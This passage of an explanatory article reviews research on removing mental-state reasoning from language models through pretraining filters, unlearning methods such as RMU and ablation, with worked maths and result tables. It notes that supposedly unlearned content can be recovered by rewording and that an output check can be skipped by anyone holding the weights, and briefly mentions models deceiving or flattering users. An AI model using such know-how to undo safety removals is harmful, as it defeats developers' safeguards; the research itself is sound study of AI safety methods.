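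Kouwenhoven and colleagues also traced the bias to a pattern in the internal activity of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. They calculated how its activity differed between passages ending in *thinks* and matching passages ending in an action. When they added this difference to its activity on the action passages, the model named the original place more often, as if those passages had ended in *thinks*.

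A filter that removed *thinks* from the corpus would presumably prevent this bias. The model would then do worse on some false-belief tests, and a careless developer might conclude that it could no longer track beliefs. But the larger models could also tell the two situations apart without the word, and removing the bias gives no reason to expect them to lose that ability. However, these models had all seen *think* many times in training, which may have helped them learn to track beliefs even in stories that don't use it. Testing this would require a model trained without the word.

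### Filtering experiments in grammar

Linguists have already run similar experiments on grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes several that Jumelet, Abhinav Patil and others ran with small models and 83 million tokens of Wikipedia. In one, they deleted every sentence whose subject contains a phrase like "of lights", as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". They trained a model on the rest and tested whether it preferred *doesn't* to *don't* in such sentences. The model could still work out the answer from indirect evidence, which is text that teaches a pattern without giving direct examples of it. Simple sentences show that verbs agree with their subjects, and phrases like "of lights" also occur outside the subject.

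They built 15 such filters. On the tests that each filter targeted, transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, lost only 4.6 percentage points on average and still scored 68.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A few losses were much larger, including 29 points on sentences in which a word such as *ever* depends on *only*. Even where a model still rated the right sentence higher, the margin was usually smaller, so filtering had weakened most of the knowledge without removing it.

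In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 10 to 50 million words, about as much language as a young child hears. They removed direct examples of four constructions that linguists have long considered hard to learn from experience alone. The models still scored above chance on all four, though sometimes barely. At 50 million words, they scored 85 per cent on when *want to* can become *wanna*, but only 54 per cent on forming certain questions. Restoring the direct examples had no consistent effect.

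Models learn less well when the filter removes particular words. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than in the earlier grammar experiments. After they removed sentences containing reflexive pronouns such as *himself*, accuracy at choosing the right pronoun fell from 75.0 to 49.9 per cent, which is chance. For words such as *ever* and *anymore*, whose use depends on a negative or something similar, accuracy fell from 86 to 54 per cent. But for sentences like "There are few cars", it fell only from 98.1 to 91.3 per cent.

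The models that fell to chance were tested on sentences containing words they had never seen. For "There are few cars", the researchers had removed a construction, and the model still saw *there*, *are* and *few* in other sentences. Their filter also missed about a fifth of the examples, which may explain part of the high score. They trained only one model for each condition, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

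A model trained without the word *thinks* would probably do badly on "David thinks the wine is in the" for the same reason that Sindlinger and colleagues' model did badly on *himself*. This failure would be poor evidence that the model couldn't reason about David's belief. It might still correctly complete "David goes to get the wine from the", which contains only familiar words.

The same researchers tried to remove facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. They deleted every Wikipedia sentence that mentioned both the country and the city, and many that mentioned only one. A model trained on the rest still answered correctly for 398 of the 659 facts that the unfiltered model had gotten right. Some of these answers may have been good guesses, because the test offered a fixed list of options. Still, a model can learn even a simple fact from text that never obviously states it.

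*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) gives more reason for caution about indirect evidence. The study added invented words to the training text. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the models learned to use a new word from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ask whether models in the filtering experiments generalised, or whether leftover patterns of neighbouring words kept their scores above chance.

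In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find the sentences responsible using influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a particular behaviour of the finished model. For 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the direct examples, picked out the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and trained new models without them. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed similar sentences at random. When direct examples were included in the ranking, they typically made up only about 6 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences.

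The influential sentences often shared part of the pattern's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models judge which noun a pronoun refers to in much more complicated sentences. If models learn mental-state reasoning in the same way, most of the text that teaches it might not look like text about mental states. A cookbook author's remark that she opened the wrong cupboard, for instance, could help a model learn about false beliefs.

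Rathi and Radford proposed filtering data by how much each piece contributes to an ability. Influence functions could supply such a filter, but it would be imprecise. Sindlinger and colleagues checked the ten highest-ranked sentences for each grammar question. With the best method, between 30 and 86 per cent of these were direct examples, depending on the construction, though many of the others were related in some way.

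Grammar is also easier than mental-state reasoning to learn from the text that remains after filtering. The filters Jumelet and his colleagues used each removed between 0.01 and 18.5 per cent of sentences, and most removed less than 3 per cent, so most of the indirect evidence remained. A thorough mental-state filter would delete much of the indirect evidence about mental states along with the direct examples. Grammar tests also typically depend on a single sentence. To predict where Ruth will look for the cake, a model has to combine events from several sentences, a skill the OLMo 2 models learned much later than grammar.

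### Learning beliefs from behaviour alone

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a network can learn something about false beliefs without any language. They built small grid worlds in which artificial agents had to reach a marker and then fetch a favourite object. The agents could see only nearby squares. Occasionally, the objects changed places when an agent reached the marker. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it still headed for the square where its favourite had been.

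The researchers trained a separate network to predict what the agents would do. It received the whole grid and the agents' past movements, but no information about what an agent could see or what it believed. It learned to predict that a change within an agent's view was more likely to alter the agent's route than a change outside it. This is also the main point of Maxi's story, in which his plan stays the same because he doesn't see the chocolate being moved.

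This is the best evidence that a model could learn to predict the effects of false beliefs from a corpus stripped of mental-state terms. But the network had a much easier task than a language model would, because the agents followed consistent rules and the record of their behaviour was complete. Human authors leave out most of what their characters see and do, but they tend to include the details that matter to the plot. A story about a hidden cake, for example, usually mentions who was in the room.

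The network may also have learned only that changes an agent can't see don't affect its route. That rule would be enough to predict where Maxi will look, but it wouldn't cover beliefs that people get from each other. To predict that Ruth's brother might go looking for a guilty dog, a model has to know that people act on what others tell them. It could learn this from reports of conversations and what followed them, and those reports would remain in the corpus unless the filter also removed speech.

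### Evidence from children and deaf signers

Children learn about minds from both language and behaviour, and psychologists have tried to separate their effects. Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello (2003) trained German three-year-olds with misleading objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower. In one group, an adult talked with the children about what each object seemed to be and what it really was, without using mental-state terms. These children improved on false-belief tasks. A group that saw the objects with almost no talk did not improve. Another group heard sentences such as "She thinks that it is a flower" without misleading objects, and also improved. Children who got both the discussion and the sentences improved most.

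The talk without mental-state terms was enough to help, and it resembles what a word-list filter would leave in a corpus. But these children had been hearing *think* and *want* at home for three years, so a few training sessions could have helped them apply concepts they already had. The study shows that the words are not needed in every lesson, but it doesn't show that a learner could do without them from the start.

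Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg (2003) found that training with sentences about what people say also improves children's performance on false-belief tasks. They taught preschoolers to understand sentences such as "The boy said that he kissed Grover" when the boy had really kissed someone else. The training didn't mention beliefs. The result fits Sellars's story, in which Jones models thoughts on speech, and it suggests that a corpus with *say* but without *think* could still teach a model a lot about mental states.

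A study in Nicaragua gives more support to filtering. Deaf Nicaraguans had no shared sign language until new schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The first pupils developed a simple one, which younger pupils made richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested both groups with a false-belief task that required very little language. The older signers, by then adults, used few signs for mental states and mostly failed the task. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

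These adults had spent decades watching other people look for things in the wrong place, yet they still failed the test. Their results count against the idea that a learner can easily rebuild mental-state reasoning from behaviour alone. But the study was small, and the signers' early language was limited in many ways, not just in mental-state terms. They had also missed much of the conversation through which other people learn about the world. A filtered model would have a rich language missing one kind of word, and no known group of people is in that situation.

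Models train on thousands of times more language than anyone hears in a lifetime, which might let them find patterns in behaviour that the Nicaraguan adults missed. However, Yang and colleagues found that their models got less out of additional text than children seem to. People may also depend on language less than models do. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that some psychologists argue that even toddlers understand false beliefs if the test requires little language, while others accept only verbal tests as evidence. If toddlers do understand false beliefs, people may not need language to acquire the concept.

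### How to run the missing experiment

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest pretraining models on text that excludes the standard false-belief stories, to find out how much models depend on having seen the format. This is close to the missing experiment, and it would be a sensible starting point because such stories are easy to find and make up a tiny part of the corpus. A fuller experiment would then remove more and more mental-state text, as in the deletions from Ruth's story, and train a new model at each stage.

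| Text removed so far | What the model must have learned from if it keeps the ability |
|---|---|
| Published false-belief stories and discussions of them | Ordinary writing about people |
| Mental-state terms | Words with an intention built in, conversation and behaviour |
| Words such as *hide* and *lie* | Conversation and behaviour |
| Reported speech and dialogue | Descriptions of what people do |
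| Behaviour that only a belief explains | Text that the filter missed, or a source nobody has thought of |

A reasonable guess is that a large model would lose little of its ability to predict actions at the first two stages. Models can learn grammar from indirect evidence, and Rabinowitz's network learned from behaviour alone. The effects of the later stages are harder to predict because those stages also remove much of the indirect evidence. The Nicaraguan study suggests that removing speech could have a large effect.

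Each filtered model would need a control. If deleting a third of the corpus makes a model worse at false-belief tasks, the cause might be less varied training text. Dai and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. The filtered and control models should start from the same random weights and train on the same number of tokens. The filters should delete sentences or short passages, not whole documents.

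The models would have to be big enough to learn the ability from unfiltered text, since otherwise filtering could not remove it. Judging by the OLMo 2 results, this means at least 13 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token, so training a model that size on 4 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²³ calculations, or some 200,000 hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips. Five filtered models, five controls and an unfiltered model would take over 2 million hours, or roughly $5 million at $2 an hour. A large AI company could easily afford this, but few university groups could. Shorter runs might be enough, since OLMo 2 began to beat chance after an eighth of its training text. Repeating each run from different starting weights, as Dai and colleagues did with much smaller models, would raise the cost.

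Tests for these models should avoid every word that the filters removed, and should pair each question about David with one about where the wine really is. David should see the wine being moved in half of the passages and miss it in the other half. A model that always names the original place would then score 50 per cent on the questions about David, and would not appear to understand false beliefs.

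The researchers should test the models repeatedly during training, because a filtered model that scores at chance when training ends may never learn the ability or may just need more text. If its scores are still flat after the control's have levelled off, the filter may have removed what the model needed. If its scores have begun to rise, the filter has probably only delayed the ability, and a developer who trains a larger model for longer should expect it to appear.

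## Unlearning a skill after training

Unlearning takes far less compute than pretraining a filtered model. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), each run took about an hour on up to four GPUs for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A university group could therefore try dozens of ways to remove mental-state reasoning. Researchers have already made models unlearn coding, arithmetic and whole languages, but these skills are easier to recognise in text than mental-state reasoning, so it is much easier to decide what the model should forget.

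### The main methods

Most methods fine-tune the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

L = α_f · L_forget + α_r · L_retain

The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain term rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. The positive weights α_f and α_r set the balance between the two terms. The methods differ mainly in their forget terms.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary prediction loss, so training makes text in the forget set steadily less probable. This has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model's writing in general. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant, negative preference optimisation, limits the damage by giving an example less weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Another method, MaxEnt, trains the model to treat every possible next token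 as equally likely when it reads text from the forget set.

RMU, which comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, targets the model's internal activity instead of its answers. In slightly simplified notation, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give its loss as

L = α_f · E‖z(x_f) − c·u‖² + α_r · E‖z(x_r) − z₀(x_r)‖²

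where

- x_f is a passage from the forget set, x_r is a passage from the retain set, and E is an average over all such passages;
- z(x) is the activity at one chosen layer of the model in training as it reads x, a list of numbers for each token;
- z₀(x) is the same activity in a frozen copy of the original model;
- u is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled to length one, which stays fixed throughout training;
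- c is a positive number that sets the strength of the random pattern;
- ‖ ‖² is a squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between two lists;
- α_f and α_r are the weights of the two terms, as before.

The first term shrinks as the activity on any forget text approaches the same meaningless pattern. Later layers then receive no useful input. The second term grows if the activity on retain text drifts from the original model's. Training usually changes only weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

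Li, Pan and colleagues first tested a version that pushed the model's activity towards a pattern associated with being a novice in the subject, rather than towards a random pattern. This version lowered the score of a model with 7 billion weights on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, close to chance. The model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent.

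A third group of methods requires no further training. Researchers find neurons (individual units in a layer) that are especially active when the model uses a skill, then delete them or alter their activity.

### Skills that researchers have removed

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, were among the first to try removing a skill from a trained model. They scored each neuron by dividing its average activity on computer code by its average activity on general text, then deleted the highest-scoring 2 per cent, recalculated the scores and repeated the process. In a 6.7-billion-weight model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 80 per cent also reduced accuracy on general text by 20 per cent. When accuracy on general text fell by only 5 per cent, accuracy on code fell by about 35 per cent. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code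 was from general text. Pochinkov and Schoots expected their method could also remove harmful skills such as manipulation, but they did not test this.

Deleting neurons works badly when two skills share them. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove Python coding while keeping school mathematics, using the same pruning method, and the models produced nonsense after losing 0.01 per cent of their neurons. The first of their two proposed alternatives, Neuron Adjust, shifts a neuron's activity towards the values it usually has when the model uses a skill worth keeping. It could remove English, Spanish or Hindi with little damage to other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language.

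Their second method, Key Space Detection, records the range of internal activity that questions about a skill produce. If a new question falls within that range, the system replaces the answer with "Your query is not valid." For most of the skills they tested (mathematics, Python and seven languages), performance on the target skill fell by more than 80 per cent and performance elsewhere by less than 10 per cent. But the method only blocks the skill and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the check. To block mental-state reasoning, the check would also have to distinguish questions that need it from those that don't, and most user requests need at least a little of it.

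Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained small models on arithmetic, then changed their weights to try to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. With RMU, the model got 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems right, but only 62 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems. MaxEnt did better on both, with 1.3 and 80 per cent. *Reveal and Release* (2025) removed coding ability by having a model answer programming questions and using its answers as the forget set. The model's score on a demanding Python test fell to zero, while it kept its ability to solve mathematics problems.

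These results show that unlearning can suppress a general skill, not just facts. But training can tell the forget set from the retain set by features such as the Korean alphabet, Python keywords, or the numbers in a multiplication word problem. Mental-state reasoning has no such features, since "Where will Ruth look for the cake?" and "Where is the cake?" contain almost the same words.

### Whether one objective suits every target

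Atil and colleagues argue that developers should choose the forget term to suit what they want to remove. They studied four models and two targets, dangerous knowledge and toxic language. When they applied their objective for removing dangerous knowledge to toxic language, toxic output fell by only 2 to 3 per cent.

Atil and colleagues suspected that toxicity is represented differently at different depths of the network, so that scrambling one layer misses most of it. To check, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text at each layer of Llama 3.1, and found that classifiers from different layers mostly relied on different patterns. They then trained the models to suppress the toxic pattern separately in nine layers, and toxicity fell by 6 to 24 per cent.

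Standard RMU also did little to remove knowledge, which weakens the comparison with toxicity. It barely changed the combined score for forgetting and retained ability on three of the four models. The paper's own objective for removing knowledge scored best on three models but zero on Llama 3.1, below the unmodified model. The toxicity result is still a reason not to assume that a method that removes virology knowledge will remove mental-state reasoning, which may also be spread over many layers.

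### An attempt on false beliefs

Suppose a developer uses RMU anyway. The forget set consists of thousands of stories like this one:

> Ruth puts the cake in the bread bin and goes out. While she is away, Tom moves the cake to the oven. Ruth comes back and looks for the cake in the

The next words should be "bread bin". The retain set needs stories with the same structure but no belief. Psychologists have long used outdated photographs for this purpose:

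> A camera photographs the cake in the bread bin and switches off. An hour later, Tom moves the cake to the oven. The photograph shows the cake in the

The answer is again "bread bin", and the model again has to ignore where the cake is now. An old railway timetable would work equally well, because it still shows the nine o'clock train after the company has moved it to ten. Someone other than Ruth has to take the photograph, because if she took it and then went out, she would have a false belief in this story too, and the retain term would train the model to keep representing that belief.

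A real model's activity has thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target pattern is (6, 8). Suppose the activity on the last word of Ruth's story is (2, 1). The differences are 4 and 7, so the forget term starts at 4² + 7² = 65. The retain term starts at zero because the model hasn't changed yet.

If the layer processes both stories in the same way, any change to one also changes the other. With equal weights, the best compromise moves both halfway, by (2, 3.5). Each term is then 2² + 3.5² = 16.25, and the total is 32.5. This only half scrambles Ruth's story and also damages the photograph story. Increasing α_r would protect the photograph story but leave Ruth's almost intact.

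If the layer can tell the stories apart, it can move only Ruth's, which brings the total to zero. Training therefore favours any feature that separates the two sets. The developer hopes this feature will be Ruth's belief, but the words "looks for" would separate them just as well. The removal could then go wrong in three ways.

**The model unlearns the format of the test.** It fails questions about someone who goes out, comes back and looks for something, but it can still tell from an email thread that a colleague hasn't heard about a cancelled meeting. Something similar often happens with facts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that rewording a question or asking it in another language is often enough to recover supposedly forgotten content. Xu and colleagues mention evidence that a few tokens can account for much of a method's apparent success.

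The same shortcut can make a model answer harmless questions badly. Dang and colleagues gave unlearned models general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term from the forget set, inserted as a wrong option. Accuracy fell by 19 per cent with RMU and by 43 per cent on average with methods based on preference training, such as negative preference optimisation. Adding random noise to the retain targets during training recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for RMU. Everyday requests contain "comes back" and "looks for" far more often than "SARS-CoV-2". A model that had unlearned Ruth's story might give a nonsensical answer to a question about a cat that comes back and looks for its food.

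**The model loses track of objects.** Ruth's belief matters only at the end of the story, but RMU scrambles the activity on all 32 words, including the activity that records where the cake is. The photograph stories protect this record only in similar texts, not in a recipe where the cook moves a cake from the oven to a rack. The developer could apply the forget term only to the last few words, but this would tie the removal even more closely to the wording of the question.

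Unlearning often damages neighbouring abilities. The early version of RMU also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology, which Li, Pan and colleagues had wanted to keep. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) investigated the cause by training six small models on Wikipedia. They used the gradient-routing variant of Shilov and colleagues to separate biology from other subjects to different degrees, then unlearned biology to the same extent in each model. With both RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the least separated model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the best-separated models did. With a third method, it lost 1.3 times as much. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, suffered more than the rest.

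Tracking beliefs probably overlaps with tracking objects at least as much as biology overlaps with chemistry. The OLMo 2 model that Rivière and colleagues studied learned to track objects first, and a model may well use the same mechanisms for both. Photograph stories are meant to protect those mechanisms, but they could also undermine the removal. Li, Pan and colleagues collected harmless biology papers as a retain set, then found that general Wikipedia text worked better, because training on text too close to the forget set made the model relearn the unwanted knowledge. Wikipedia would be an awkward retain set here because its articles on wars and novels often describe people acting on mistaken beliefs.

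A model trained to forget false-belief stories keeps its ability to reason about mental states in ordinary conversation. Suppose a customer writes, "I've restarted it twice and the light is still orange." A good assistant infers that the customer wants to fix the device, thought a restart would help, and will be annoyed by advice to restart it again. The message has little in common with a typical false-belief story, in which someone moves an object while another character is away, so unlearning those stories probably does little to change how the model handles the message. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports a parallel result, in which methods such as RMU removed sensitive information from models' final answers but left it in the reasoning they wrote beforehand.

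The developer could add such messages to the forget set. But the retain set must also include customer messages, or the model will lose its ability to hold a conversation. The two sets then differ little, so the calculation gives the compromise of 32.5, and the model partly loses both that ability and the skill being unlearned.

Four kinds of question would show which of these had happened:

| Outcome | False beliefs, worded like the forget set | False beliefs, in other forms | Outdated photographs | What a customer wants |
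|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended removal | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Only the format is gone | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Object tracking is gone | Fails | Fails | Fails | May pass |
| Skill survives in conversation | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

A developer who tested only false-belief stories worded like the forget set would get the same result in every row.

### Why the forget set is hard to define

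Machine unlearning originally meant deleting the influence of particular training data, for example when a person withdraws consent. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if its developer had trained it again without that data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) calls this untraining and reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. The ideal in that case is a model trained without any examples of the behaviour.

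Untraining and unlearning differ greatly for mental-state reasoning. Untraining 5,000 false-belief stories means making the model behave as if it had been trained without them. A model trained without them would probably still predict where a character with a false belief will look, because it could learn this from other text, so untraining would require almost no change. To unlearn the skill, the developer has to use the 5,000 stories to remove what the model learned from millions of other documents.

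One can at least imagine a complete set of documents relevant to virology. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to behaviours for which such a set exists. They exclude general capabilities such as edge detection, which an image model can learn from almost any picture. Mental-state reasoning is closer to edge detection than to virology, since almost any writing about people can teach it.

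Without a complete set, there is also no clear standard for success. A model with no knowledge of virology should guess when asked about viruses, but it is much less clear how a model without mental-state reasoning should answer the customer with the orange light. It might recite the manual, or it might continue the message as if it were a story. Only a model that had never learned the skill could settle this, and the missing experiment is meant to produce one.

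Yoon and colleagues add that many requests to make a model "forget" something are policy decisions. A developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs has to decide how much chemistry it should also forget. Removing mental-state reasoning requires deciding whether it includes being polite, noticing a mistake in a question, or explaining a joke. Reasonable people would disagree, and each choice would produce a different forget set.

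### What defenders of skill unlearning can answer

Defenders of unlearning can argue that a forget set need not be complete, because unlearning generalises too. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean almost entirely with a sample of less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a case in which unlearning the steps for theft may also have removed bomb-making steps that were not in the forget set. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for Ruth's story and for the customer's message, unlearning it on stories should disable it everywhere. The results from GPT-4o suggest that the mechanism may not be shared, but ablation studies can test this more directly.

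Researchers can also improve the data. As in *Reveal and Release*, the model could write its own forget set, including quarrels, negotiations and emails as well as stories about cakes. To keep training from relying on the format, researchers could pair each text with one that differs only in what somebody knows. For example, Ruth leaves before Tom moves the cake in one version, and stays and watches in the other. If the first version is in the forget set and the second is in the retain set, the phrase "looks for" no longer distinguishes the two sets.

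However, to scramble one version and leave the other alone, the model has to detect whether Ruth missed the move. Its early layers would still do some mental-state reasoning to determine when the later ones should fail. Putting both versions in the forget set avoids this, but then training can again rely on both being about people looking for things.

The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues suggests that the side effects of unlearning depend partly on how the developer trained the model. A developer could therefore use gradient routing during pretraining to keep mental-state reasoning as separate as possible from other skills, then unlearn it later. This would not help with existing models, and routing is difficult to apply to a skill that appears in most documents. Lee and colleagues found that training a fresh network to imitate an unlearned one makes the lost skill harder to restore by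 fine-tuning.

Perhaps the best approach is to remove only a model's ability to track false beliefs and keep its understanding of what users want. This would count as a failure in the table, but many developers would prefer it to complete removal, because the model would keep much of what makes an assistant useful and might lose the ability to plan an elaborate deception. In the task that Slater and colleagues set, for instance, a model has to keep track of what a hotel guest has and hasn't seen. This goal is also easier to define and test. But the model could still flatter a lonely user, or frighten one who has just written that someone has hacked their bank account, because neither requires it to work out what the user has failed to notice.

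## Disabling the parts of a network that carry belief reasoning

An alternative to unlearning is ablation, which disables the parts of a network that mental-state reasoning depends on. Two teams have done this, mainly to learn how the ability works. Both made models worse at reasoning about beliefs but also damaged other abilities.

### Altering the weights that belief stories depend on

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the individual weights that matter most when a model completes a belief story. They wrote stories modelled on Kosinski's, such as one in which James leaves his car keys in a drawer and his wife moves them to a cabinet while he is out. For each story, they calculated how quickly the model's error on the last word would change if they nudged each weight. If g_ik is the result for weight i and story k, and n is the number of stories,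 the sensitivity of weight i is

F_i = (g_i1² + g_i2² + … + g_in²) / n

In a fully trained model, F_i approximates how steeply the error climbs as the weight moves away from its current value.

Disabling the most sensitive weights made the models much worse at predicting text of any kind. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated the same score on ordinary web pages and excluded every weight that also ranked near the top on those pages. They replaced each weight still selected with the average of the unselected weights in the same matrix. They tried selections of 25 different sizes, up to 0.005 per cent of the weights, and reported the one that lowered each model's belief scores most. This choice probably exaggerates the declines somewhat, although altering random weights had almost no effect.

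Altering at most 0.003 per cent of Llama-3-8B's weights, or roughly 240,000 out of 8 billion, lowered its average score on eight belief tasks from 61.7 to 49.0 per cent. With a limit of 0.004 per cent, the average for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B fell from 66.9 to 43.4 per cent.

However, only two of the eight tasks involve a false belief. In the other six, the character knows the truth, for example because James watches his wife move the keys, or because she leaves them where they are. A model that had lost only the ability to track false beliefs would score as well as before on these six control tasks. The table lists the scores that Wu and colleagues report for each kind of task.

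| Model | False beliefs, before | False beliefs, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 26% | 63% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 19% | 73% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78% | 80% | 55% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15% | 34% | 46% | 40% |
| Average of all 14 models except Jamba | 41% | 32% | 63% | 50% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67% | 68% | 60% | 62% |

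The removal looks fairly selective in Llama-3-8B, but that model is unusual. Across the 14 models, scores fell by about 9 points on false beliefs and 13 points on the controls. Only five models had a larger drop on false beliefs than on the controls.

Some false-belief scores rose. On stories about mislabelled containers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 87.5 to 96 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 18.5 to 54.5 per cent. These gains may not reflect a better understanding of false beliefs. On the matching control with an open container, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 41 to 17 per cent. A model that repeats the label whatever the character has seen would do well on the false-belief version and badly on this control, so the change may have made the model more likely to repeat the label.

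### What else those weights do

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to repeat passages of up to 100 tokens word for word. Most did much worse after the change, especially on long passages. A model that can't reliably copy 100 tokens will probably also have trouble following a story of that length, whether or not any character holds a false belief.

Most models also scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Scores fell most on business ethics, while those on questions that rely on remembered facts or school mathematics fell little or even rose. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the weights serve social reasoning in particular. But scores on logical fallacies also fell sharply, and spotting a fallacy has little to do with anyone's beliefs.

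Leaving the weights that matter for web text out of the disabled set only partly protected general language ability. Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.1 to 7.5, close to the 7.8 of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which has less than half as many weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would have to guess among at each step. In some other models, it barely changed.

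Wu and colleagues' explanation involves word order. In most language models, attention lets each token collect information from earlier ones. The model compares a list of numbers from the current token, called a query, with a list from each earlier token, called a key. Rotary position encoding rotates these lists by angles that depend on each token's position, so the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are. The sensitive weights cluster where this scheme produces the strongest activity. Altering them redirected attention, which in one part of Llama-3-8B moved from words such as "the" and "of" to commas.

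Jamba-1.5-Mini combines attention with another kind of layer and does not use rotary encoding. None of the list lengths lowered its average belief score, which rose from 61.8 to 63.4 per cent at the length that Wu and colleagues report. They conclude that Jamba's mental-state reasoning works differently. It is at least as likely that the method mainly breaks rotary encoding, so models that use it can no longer follow the text and their belief scores fall.

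Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests in a Stevens Institute of Technology release that models use their patterns for tracking words to form internal "beliefs". That is plausible, but the experiment could not show that any of the weights are specific to beliefs. The stories that Wu and colleagues used to find the weights included the controls, and some questions were about where the keys really were. Their method therefore selects weights that help complete stories of this type. A comparison with web text would not remove the weights for following objects through a story, because few words on an average web page depend on that skill.

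### Switching off units that respond to beliefs

Neuroscientists find the brain regions involved in thinking about minds by scanning the same people as they read false-belief stories and as they read about outdated photographs, then looking for regions that are more active during the belief stories. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to language models in *On Emergent Social World Models* to test whether the models use the same machinery for mental-state reasoning and for pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony and hints).

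GPT-5 wrote 1,400 new stories in the style of those used in four brain-imaging studies. One set includes false-belief stories and control stories, such as one about an outdated printed bus timetable. Another set uses the same story for both conditions and changes only the question. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and he rejects it. The belief question asks what Ben thinks Nora was doing, and the control question asks how much money he has now. The other two sets contrast irony and deception with literal or meaningless remarks, and deliberate harm with accidents.

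Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded the activity of every unit just before the model answered. For stories that don't come in matched pairs, a unit's score is

t = (m_b − m_c) / √(s_b²/n_b + s_c²/n_c)

where m is the unit's average activity, s² is its variance and n is the number of stories, for belief stories (b) and controls (c). The score is far from zero if the unit's activity differs between the two sets by much more than chance variation would explain. The researchers set the units with the largest significant differences to zero, up to 1 per cent of all units. For comparison, they separately zeroed an equal number of the units that differed least.

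They did this in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, selecting units in eight ways. They then tested the models on mental-state reasoning, pragmatics and two basic language tests, which covered grammar and whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives their estimates of the decline for all models and selection methods combined. Larger numbers mean bigger declines, but they come from a statistical model and are not percentage points.

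| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state reasoning declines | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Supported |
| It declines more than after the control ablation | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Supported |
| Pragmatics declines | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Supported |
| It declines more than after the control ablation | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Supported |
| Grammar and basic inference do not decline | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | Supported |
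| Pragmatics declines more than grammar and basic inference | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | Not supported |

Zeroing the belief-related units did only slightly more damage than the control ablation. Mental-state reasoning fell by 0.25, but it also fell by 0.19 when the researchers instead zeroed the units that responded least to the difference between the stories. About three-quarters of the decline therefore did not depend on choosing belief-related units. The proportion for pragmatics is almost the same.

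The failed prediction was meant to show that the damage was specific to mental-state reasoning. The experiment didn't detect a decline in grammar or basic inference, but it was too imprecise to rule out one as large as the decline in mental-state reasoning.

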